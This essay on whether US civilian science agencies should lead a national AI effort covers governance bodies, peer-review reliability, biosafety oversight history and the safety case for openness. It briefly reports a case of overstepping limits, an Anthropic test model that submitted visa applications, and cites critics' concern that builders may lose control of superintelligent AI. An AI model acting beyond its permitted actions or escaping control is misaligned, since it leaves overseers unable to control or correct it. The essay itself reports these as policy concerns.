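# Civilian science agencies and open research as a way to run a national AI effort

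## The agencies, the proposals and who leads US government work on AI now

A national AI effort is a programme in which a government directs, funds or builds advanced artificial intelligence as a national goal. In the United States, private companies build the leading systems. Since 2024, a congressional commission and a number of researchers have argued that the government should play a far larger role, or will have to. Most of them envision something like a wartime weapons project. But the government could instead draw on the way it ordinarily pays for science, in which a civilian agency awards money on the advice of independent experts, and universities do the research and publish the results. A "science-agency lead" would put such an agency in charge of the national AI effort and run it through open research.

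The appeal of this approach is mostly about safety. Supporters of open research expect people who neither work for a programme nor depend on it to find faults that insiders miss or keep quiet about. Sceptics reply that an open programme is easy to steal from, that grants are slow, and that science agencies have never run AI development on the scale of the big companies. How much weight each side's arguments deserve depends on the kind of national effort in question.

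### Three kinds of effort, and three ways to lead one

The most ambitious version is building frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable so far. That takes data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, engineers who are in high demand, and tight security for the model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

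A national effort can also mean giving researchers computing, data and access to models, so that a chemist at a state university can attempt work that otherwise only a company could afford. And it can mean funding a safety research programme to study why models mislead their users, how to test for dangerous abilities, and how to keep control of systems that act on their own.

People often switch between these meanings, and this seriously weakens the argument. A good record in funding safety research is weak evidence that an agency could train a frontier model. The danger of stolen weights is a serious objection to a university consortium that builds frontier models, but it barely applies to a grant for a theorist with a laptop.

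"Lead" is just as ambiguous. A lead agency sets a programme's goals, controls its money and answers for its results, but an agency can do less than that and still have the title. It can coordinate, which means calling the meetings, writing the common plan and stopping two departments from buying the same thing. It can fund, which means choosing who gets the money and checking what they did with it. Or it can operate, which means its own staff or contractors run the machines and its head answers to Congress if there is a security breach. NASA operated the Apollo programme. A White House committee that drafts a strategy only coordinates, even if it is called the lead.

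### The science agencies

Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to support research, and most of its budget, around $9 billion a year in the mid-2020s, goes to universities through competitive awards. Researchers submit proposals, other experts in the field review them, and NSF staff choose which to fund, a process NSF calls merit review. For larger projects such as telescopes and supercomputers, NSF has long used cooperative agreements, under which it provides funding and stays closely involved while a university or another organization runs the project. NSF's leadership has been troubled since its director resigned in April 2025.

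The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President and coordinates the research agencies. It dates from 1976, has a small staff, and has no laboratories or grants budget of its own. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also the President's science adviser. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave OSTP the job of coordinating federal AI research. In January 2026, the House Science Committee held a hearing with Kratsios as the only witness. The hearing's charter, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), lists renewal of the act among the hearing's purposes. Kratsios told the committee that the White House was coordinating the administration's AI strategy across the government. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that he summarized the strategy as three priorities, which do not include outside scrutiny of frontier models: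 removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a partnership led by NSF, not a separate agency. Federal bodies and companies contribute computing time, data and models, and researchers apply to use them. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is tiny compared with what a single large AI company spends. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has called on Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would write NAIRR into law and increase its funding. Lawfare compares the situation with the 1980s, when US chipmakers fell behind Japan and Congress put nearly $1 billion into a joint research project with industry.

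Unlike these bodies, the Department of Energy has its own laboratories, seventeen in all. Universities, companies and non-profits run all but one of them under contract, and the laboratories house some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. The department is a civilian agency and a leading funder of physics, but it also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It descends, through the Atomic Energy Commission, from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists publish everything they do, while others at the same site need a security clearance to enter the room where they work. Anyone who wants a science agency to lead has to decide whether the department counts as one. It can fund and run research and keep secrets, so it avoids several of the usual objections to putting a science agency in charge, but it is also the one least committed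 to openness.

### Who leads in late 2026

No single body does. Five share the work, and none of them builds frontier models, which remain the companies' business.

| Body | Its part in AI | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Policy across departments; dealings with AI companies | Coordinate |
| OSTP | Research policy; general leadership of the Genesis Mission | Coordinate |
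| Department of Energy | The Genesis Mission; supercomputers and laboratories | Coordinate, fund, operate |
| NSF | NAIRR; research grants to universities | Coordinate, fund |
| Department of Commerce | Voluntary reviews of companies' new models | Operate the reviews |

The Genesis Mission is the government's main programme for using AI in science. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, describing a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Energy Department to build a shared platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots carry out experiments. The Energy Secretary had 60 days to pick at least twenty scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials,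 and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order provided no funding and makes the work depend on what Congress appropriates.

Genesis mostly supplies researchers with computing, data and tools. It also builds models, but these are for science and are not meant to overtake the companies' models in general ability. The order makes the Energy Secretary responsible for carrying out the mission, while the President's science adviser, who directs OSTP, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. OSTP's director therefore already leads a national AI effort on paper, but the Energy Secretary controls the laboratories and supercomputers.

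A separate task force handles policy on the companies' own models. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 as the Super Intelligence Force, using the administration's preferred name for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Riley also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the members will include Vice President JD Vance and two cabinet secretaries, Scott Bessent of the Treasury and Pete Hegseth of Defense. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, who was the administration's AI czar until March, advise from outside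 government. The group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Nobody on that list runs a science agency. The press has not named Kratsios as a member, but OSTP has had some involvement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios attended the task force's meeting with AI companies on 3 December. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the study is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

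Kratsios co-chairs that council with Sacks, so the scientific advice does pass through OSTP's director, but it may not be independent. *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory Council* names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin among the first thirteen appointees. They know the subject, but people with large stakes in AI companies do not provide outside scrutiny of those companies in the ordinary sense.

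The Force can do little more than coordinate. Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that it has no statutory authority and no budget. It considered no new laws or rules at its first meeting. It does have access to the companies and the President's backing. Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the safety accord that AI chief executives signed in September, while Michael is building a system for AI developers to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The first case to reach the Force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

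Most of the concrete action so far has come from that voluntary accord. At the December meeting, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and they aim to have independent board committees reviewing compliance. The White House said the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor that a company picks and pays is some check on it, but a weaker one than a university group that can publish whatever it finds.

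The Force had issued no final report by early December 2026. It has 120 days from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Its direction is already fairly clear. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and has rejected a coordinated slowdown. Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the work might end with AI regulation divided among several agencies. Curi also describes rival camps inside the group, with Bessent and Wiles quietly encouraging some oversight while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow the companies down and reduce competition.

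The Commerce Department provides what oversight exists, by managing voluntary reviews of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put top models through these reviews by October 2026. Commerce's AI centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and renamed to fit the "super intelligence" vocabulary, is the government's closest equivalent to a technical examiner of frontier models. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there have lately also had to report informally to a White House office. The story raised concerns about the centre's independence.

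### The Manhattan Project proposals and their critics

The best-known call for a government programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies the highest priority rating in the government's purchasing system. It named no lead agency, but the contracts for industry and the Pentagon's role suggest a defence programme. The recommendation hardly mentions universities.

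Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a related argument that June in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be running some form of project to build general AI by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave a technology of such military importance to start-ups. The project would not require nationalising the companies. Aschenbrenner pictured something closer to defence contracting, or a joint venture of government, cloud providers and AI companies, with the core researchers moving to a secure site. Aschenbrenner also thought this the better outcome, chiefly because companies could not keep their weights and research secrets from Chinese intelligence, and because a clear lead would leave time for safety work. Both reasons depend on secrecy, since publishing the project's methods would shrink the lead and the time available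 for safety work.

Aschenbrenner's forecast, which runs to 2028, has so far come true only in part. Intelligence and defence officials now have a large say in AI policy, as he expected, but the research teams still work for private companies, and the government's main tools are a voluntary accord and voluntary reviews.

Two papers object to a Manhattan-style project for different reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a crash programme of that size could not stay hidden and that China would sabotage it rather than let it succeed. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if superintelligent AI would bring decisive military power, as supporters of a race assume, then a rival has every reason to strike before the other side gets it. The builders may also lose control of the AI, and whoever does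 control it may no longer need to heed voters or courts. The first paper recommends deterrence and the second recommends international cooperation. Neither proposes open research, so supporters of science agencies can cite these papers against a Manhattan-style project but need other support for their own proposal.

Other critics want the work spread out. Rose Hadshar and colleagues, writing for the research group Forethought in 2024, tentatively favored several Western projects over one. They accepted that a single project might be more secure, but argued that it would concentrate too much power. In 2025 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, started the ATOM Project, a campaign calling for American laboratories with about ten thousand leading chips each to build models that anyone can download and study. There are also many proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European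 physics laboratory that publishes its results and belongs to its member states. Most of these are European or international and would not settle which US agency should lead.

No one has proposed in any detail that NSF or OSTP should lead. No published plan states what a frontier programme under NSF would cost, where the chips would be housed, who would hold the weights, or which results would go unpublished. The nearest thing to a plan is the campaign to enlarge NAIRR, but its backers want NSF to supply researchers, not to direct the development of advanced AI. Lawfare pairs the NAIRR bill with more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the home of Commerce's AI centre, which would spread the work over two agencies without putting either in charge. OSTP's general leadership of Genesis comes closest to a science-agency lead, but the Energy Department operates the programme.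 Anyone assessing the case for a science-agency lead therefore has to assemble it from arguments for open science, the agencies' record, and complaints against a secret project. Both sides' views call for caution, because supporters have not had to defend a budget and opponents have mostly not bothered to attack the idea.

The case for a civilian lead is roughly that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so the most valuable thing a national effort could produce is knowledge of how these systems fail. That knowledge improves when many people with different employers can repeat a test, dispute a result and publish the dispute. Companies have a commercial reason to hold back bad news about their models, and a defence programme would classify it. NSF and its university partners already have independent reviewers, published results and researchers whose careers do not depend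 on a product launch. A civilian lead might also look less threatening to other countries, and it would let more people than a few executives and officials understand a powerful technology.

The case against also starts from the fact that the systems are dangerous. If a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, publishing its weights or the recipe for it gives that help to everyone, and a campus is a poor place to protect either from a foreign intelligence service. Review panels take months to decide, while the companies release new models in less time. NSF has never trained a frontier model or managed anything like the industrial operation that training one requires, and OSTP has never managed a large operation of any kind. Their independence is also doubtful, since both answer to the President, who can replace their directors. And if the companies keep building frontier models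 whatever the government does, an open programme that lags well behind them may end up studying outdated systems without access to the dangerous ones.

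## Peer review as a way to choose research and as a way to check safety

Independent reviewers are one of the main attractions of having a science agency lead the effort, but most peer review is meant to judge the merit of research rather than make it safer. In proposal review, experts read a plan before it is funded and judge whether the work is worth doing. In paper review, they read a finished manuscript for a journal or conference and judge whether the results are sound and important. In hazard review, a committee decides whether an experiment is safe enough to start and what precautions it needs.

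An agency can be good at reviewing proposals but have little practice reviewing research for hazards. Grant panels reward clever plans, so they could rate very highly a clever plan for making a flu virus spread more easily between mammals.

NSF mainly reviews proposals. Journals and conferences review papers, and NSF leaves most hazard review to the universities it funds. Those universities have committees that review experiments on people, animals and genetically altered organisms, but they usually have none for AI.

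### How NSF chooses what to fund

NSF usually begins with a solicitation, a public notice of what it wants to fund, who may apply and how much money there is. Researchers apply through their universities, and staff check that each proposal follows the rules. The proposal then goes to a programme officer, whom NSF describes as a scientist, engineer or educator, and usually to experts outside the agency.

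NSF reviewers judge a proposal on its "intellectual merit", meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its "broader impacts", meaning its potential to benefit society. For both criteria, they consider whether the ideas are original, the plan well reasoned, the team qualified and the resources adequate, according to the University of Utah's *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities*. It lists national security among the benefits a project might bring, but no item on the list concerns the harm a successful project might do.

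A reviewer could raise such harm under broader impacts, but that criterion carries less weight in practice. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, surveyed the agency's staff for a 2025 report. Of those surveyed, 61% gave more weight to intellectual merit and only 5% to broader impacts. While 96% thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, 53% thought so for broader impacts. The board proposed renaming broader impacts "Societal Benefits", which would make it an even less natural place to discuss danger.

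Outside experts send in separate written reviews of a proposal, meet as a panel, or do both. NSF closes the panel meetings to the public to protect private information, according to PRIA's *Proposal Review; Notice of Meetings* (2025). The experts only advise the programme officer, who considers their comments along with the balance of the whole portfolio and recommends an award or a rejection. A senior manager approves the recommendation, and a grants office checks the budget and issues the money. Since August 2025, a presidential order has also given political appointees a say in awards.

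In December 2025, NSF reduced the amount of outside review it requires. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that the minimum fell from three external reviewers to two, and that in some cases only one has to come from outside the agency. The policy text circulated by the University of Utah limits the use of a single outside reviewer to "rare circumstances" and presents the changes as a way to cut workload and backlogs. Panels also became optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*.

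In fiscal 2025, NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals and made 8,377 competitive awards, a success rate of about 19%. The rate was 28% in fiscal 2020 and 26% in fiscal 2021, according to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023). In September 2026, the last month of the fiscal year, Zhang (2026) reported that NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years. When NSF rejects about four out of five proposals, reviewers have to rank the good ones as well as weed out the bad ones, and ranking good proposals is the task they do worst.

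### How reliable the choices are

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They gave 43 reviewers the same set of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

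That overstates the problem somewhat. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) pointed out in *When zero may not be zero* that the applications were all of top quality. Judges who can easily tell good singers from bad ones may still disagree about the finalists, so a study of finalists alone will make them look useless. Other researchers later ran a larger experiment with 412 scientists and 48 NIH proposals, only half of which NIH had funded, and agreement was still low. And because NSF funds only 19% of proposals, much of its reviewers' work is choosing among the strong ones.

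Meeting as a panel does not clearly make peer review more reliable. In slides on the same research programme, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 among members of the same panel, but agreement between different panels was −0.05, close to chance.

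Replacing a few harsh or lazy reviewers would remove little of the disagreement in peer review. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and traced only 3.1% of the disagreement to reviewers' stable habits. Most of it was tied to the particular application or could not be explained by the data. Reliability was moderate, at 0.50 to 0.65. A score of 0.75 counts as good and means that three-quarters of the variation in scores comes from the applications themselves.

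Hesselberg and colleagues also cite an early study of NSF reviews that estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at between 0.17 and 0.37. By a standard formula, if one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Reaching 0.75 would take between 6 and 15 reviewers per proposal. Three reviewers give 0.38 to 0.64, and two give 0.29 to 0.54. These estimates are rough because the NSF figures are old, but they suggest that the December 2025 change made review meaningfully less reliable.

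In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether NIH peer reviewers gave better scores to more productive research, using more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants in the same field and year, and after controlling for the applicant's record and institution, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. So the reviewers saw something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

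But the sample included many grants with scores too weak to be funded today. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, reanalyzed the same data using only the 102,740 grants in the top 20 percentiles. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH could fund only half of those grants and chose them by score, a grant in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% under random selection. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the top fifth and that the agency then choose from that group at random or by its own priorities.

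Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded and measure success by output. Output is a poor measure for AI safety research, because a careful demonstration that a popular safety method fails might be worth more than a dozen well-cited papers that assume it works.

Two experiments have tested how consistently an AI conference selects papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first in 2014 as organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by giving about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The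 committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random choice at the same acceptance rate. Again, about half the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

Reviewers were better at judging weaker papers than stronger ones. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found no relation between the scores of accepted papers and their citations, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measured how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding. They agreed 81–82% of the time on the weaker applications and 33–35% of the time on the best ones, and greater expertise made no difference.

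AI's growth may be making peer review even less reliable. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, modelled first-round scores at ICLR, another leading AI conference, where the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 in 2023 to 40,458 in 2027. They estimated that a second run with fresh reviewers would again have accepted 56% of the papers accepted in 2023, but only 47% of those accepted in 2027. Most of the latest drop in the quality of the accepted list came from fewer reviews per paper and a cruder scoring scale, rather than from worse judgment.

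Huang (2026) is less pessimistic in *The Review Lottery*, estimating from ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The two results are compatible, since Arbuzov and colleagues also found that final scores had held steady up to 2025. They worry that reviewers converge during discussion without learning anything new about the paper. When they simulated that convergence, agreement rose and the selected papers got worse.

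None of these researchers tested a funder choosing among AI proposals, which ought to be harder than judging finished papers. Even so, their evidence matters more for some kinds of national effort than for others. An agency that funds hundreds of safety projects can tolerate noisy choices, because each mistake is small and some good ideas will be funded anyway. Noise may even help, if it stops one school of thought from winning every award. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced trials of "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the panel would reject. For a frontier model, however, the agency would be choosing one or two very expensive designs, and a panel whose verdict might flip with a change of members is a bad way to choose them.

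Beygelzimer and colleagues also produced rare direct evidence on whether reviewers of AI papers can spot problematic work. Reviewers at NeurIPS could flag papers for ethical concerns. Among the papers that both committees reviewed, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the flags were not meaningless. They covered many concerns besides danger, and reviewers were unsure what to flag. Still, an agency that relied on ordinary reviewers to notice hazards in passing would miss many of them.

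### Asilomar and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Hazard review works better as a separate job with its own committee and rules. A science agency has done this before, through NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which for more than four decades oversaw experiments that join DNA from different organisms.

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter urging scientists to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses, until someone had assessed the danger. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt.

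NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to sealed laboratories with airlocks at P4. For some riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines ruled out six kinds of experiment, including copying the genes for botulinum toxin.

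The committee met in public, unlike NSF's grant panels, and in 1978 the government added more members from outside science. Universities had to set up local biosafety committees, which reviewed most experiments themselves. The revised rules required each local committee to have at least two members with no other tie to the institution. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up Harvard's riskier experiments for months while a board of residents studied them. The board then let the work go ahead with extra precautions.

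Some local committees were much weaker than the rules implied. In 2004 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, asked hundreds of local committees for their minutes and found that some had rarely or never met. NIH did not require committees to post their minutes online until June 2025.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were never law. Congress debated bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. A university that took NIH funds for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever paid for it, or risk losing its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his funding. Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether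 to follow the guidelines.

As evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe, NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. The committee moved on to gene therapy and debated the first human trials in public. In 1997 NIH took away the committee's power to approve trials, since the Food and Drug Administration reviewed them too. Two years later an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Officials then discovered that researchers using the same type of virus to carry genes had properly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to NIH. The committee stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019, when NIH renamed it and gave it a general advisory role.

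This is good evidence that a science agency can write technical safety rules quickly, enforce them on its grantees and loosen them as knowledge improves. It is weaker evidence that such a system prevents disasters. Recombinant DNA research caused no known outbreak in those years, but most biologists came to think the original fears were exaggerated, so there may have been little to prevent.

### NIH and dangerous pathogens

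NIH has a worse record on research whose danger is more obvious. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Serious debate about whether the work was too dangerous began when the papers were ready for publication, long after a hazard review could have stopped the experiments.

In October 2014 the government paused funding for this kind of work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, introduced a new review. NIH staff had to identify proposals likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen and refer them to a department committee, which weighed the risks and benefits before NIH could fund them.

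Referral was the weak point. NIH sent only a handful of projects to the committee in the first five years. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the department for not defining when a project was "reasonably anticipated" to produce such a pathogen, which left staff at the funding agency to work that out for themselves. The department also kept the reviewers' names secret, so outsiders could not easily judge the committee's few decisions.

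The best-known failure involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff decided that its bat coronavirus experiments did not fall under the funding pause, but told EcoHealth to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times better than the original. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth said that it had reported the result in 2018. It submitted a later progress report almost two years late, and in 2023 the department's inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively. NIH says that the viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The oversight was still weak, because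 it relied on EcoHealth to report problems and on NIH to notice if it did not.

Policy changed again on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes an infectious agent more harmful or easier to spread. Broader rules from the Biden administration had been due to take effect the next day. The order ended federal funding for such research in China and other countries of concern, and paused it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. OSTP had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline. Meanwhile, NIH had to apply the order's broad definition to its existing grants, and by July it had identified about 40 projects for suspension, including tuberculosis studies that some researchers considered routine.

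So NIH went from referring almost nothing to suspending work that may have been harmless. OSTP missed its deadline even though it had a presidential order and decades of earlier rules to draw on, which is awkward for the case that science agencies should lead an AI effort. Hazard rules for AI would be harder to write, because biologists can at least sort experiments by organism, while nobody can yet reliably tell from a training plan which dangerous abilities a model will have.

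### Whether a funder can police what it pays for

Critics of NIH blame these failures on a conflict of interest. A funding agency's budget and prestige depend on the success of its field, and its staff have often spent their careers in that field. Finding a serious hazard delays research, angers grantees and invites Congress to ask why the agency paid for the work. This gives the agency reason to define hazards narrowly and to refer few projects to anyone else. Outsiders may not notice if the agency also controls what they see.

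The Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of one agency both promoting a technology and regulating its safety. Congress gave it both jobs for nuclear power, and critics came to believe that it favored promotion over safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Senator Rand Paul has proposed a similar separation for biology. His Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024, would create an independent board that could block federal funding for dangerous life-sciences research.

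Defenders of review by funders reply that the funder has the experts and can act before Congress does. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, but NIH had binding conditions on its grants within two years of Berg's letter. Funders are also not always too permissive, since most biologists later thought the 1976 guidelines were stricter than necessary. A separate regulator may lack technical staff or grow close to the people it regulates.

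The reply is strongest when the funder works in the open. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee sat inside NIH and had the same conflict of interest, but it argued in public and had members from outside science. The pathogen committee sat one level higher, which should have made it more independent, but it met in secret and saw only the cases NIH chose to send. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first committee had an easier problem, but it suggests that moving the reviewers to another office achieves little if the funder still decides which cases they see.

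This approach has had at least one small trial in AI. In 2020 Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI began to withhold its grants until applicants had described the risks their projects posed to society and a faculty panel had reviewed their plans for reducing them. The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. These are self-reports from people who wanted the money, and the projects were far below frontier scale. Still, NSF could attach a similar condition to its AI grants and to NAIRR computing time. It could also copy NIH's rule that a university must apply the guidelines to all its relevant research, whoever funds it.

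Making hazard review a condition of federal grants would cover universities but not the companies that build frontier models. In the 1970s most genetic engineering took place in laboratories that depended on federal grants, so the threat of losing that money was enough to make them comply. OpenAI and Anthropic do not depend on NSF grants, and NSF has no power to stop them from training a model. Any agency would need a law or the companies' consent to review their work for hazards.

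## The argument that openness makes AI safer

A hazard committee sees only the work submitted to it. Supporters of open research want a wider check as well. They argue that if a programme publishes its work, anyone with the skill and a reason to look can search it for faults without asking permission. How well this works depends on what the programme publishes.

### What a programme can open

In AI, "open" usually describes a model whose weights anyone can download. But a national programme could also publish or withhold its findings, methods, training data, code, and records of its decisions and accidents.

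| What the programme opens | What outsiders can do with it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, including failed safety tests | Dispute the conclusions and look for the same fault elsewhere | Knowledge that a weakness exists |
| Methods | Repeat the work | A recipe, for those with enough computing power |
| Training data | Trace bad behaviour to its source | Any dangerous or private material in the data |
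| Code | Find bugs and rerun experiments | Saved labour |
| Weights | Test and alter the model without permission | The model itself, with safeguards they can remove |
| Decisions and accidents | Judge the programme's management | Usually little |

A programme can be open about some things and closed about others. It could publish every failed safety test without releasing a model, or release the weights without reporting its accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which treats openness as several separate choices, each a matter of degree.

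The safety argument for openness comes down to four claims:

1. Outsiders find faults that insiders miss.
2. Faults found in public get fixed.
3. Disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.
4. Closed programmes hide their faults.

Publishing makes AI safer only if outsiders find something new, someone acts on it, and the published work helps defenders more than attackers. Even then, the risk is justified only if a secret programme would be worse at finding and fixing its own faults.

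### Outsiders find faults that insiders miss

Bostrom speculates, without data, that outsiders who do not share the developers' hopes for a system should help more with its safety than with its capability. He reasons that developers soon notice when a system is less capable than they hoped, because it fails at its task. They get much less feedback about safety, so wishful thinking about it can last longer.

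Cryptography provides a recent example of open security testing. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message or a software update. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of the signatures in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for such schemes in 2022 and has judged them in the open ever since. Each team publishes its full design, and anyone may try to break it. The HAWK team also supplied a deliberately weak version, HAWK-256, for people to practise on. In a December 2025 reminder about round 2, Yi-Kai Liu of NIST was still encouraging researchers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

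HAWK did well for a long time. NIST kept it among 14 candidates in 2024 and among nine in its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (14 May 2026), which allowed about two more years for review. But NIST warned that researchers needed to understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" better.

Those assumptions concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. HAWK starts from a simple grid and disguises it. The public key describes the disguised grid, and the secret key is the transformation that undoes the disguise. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an attacker who found a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could recover the secret key by solving a problem of about half the original size. Pulles, a member of the HAWK team, presented the weakness at a NIST conference in September 2025, in a talk listed as *Hawk*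 (2025). But nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

An AI model found one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and check the attack. The one researcher who worked with it mostly gave advice on project management, and had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

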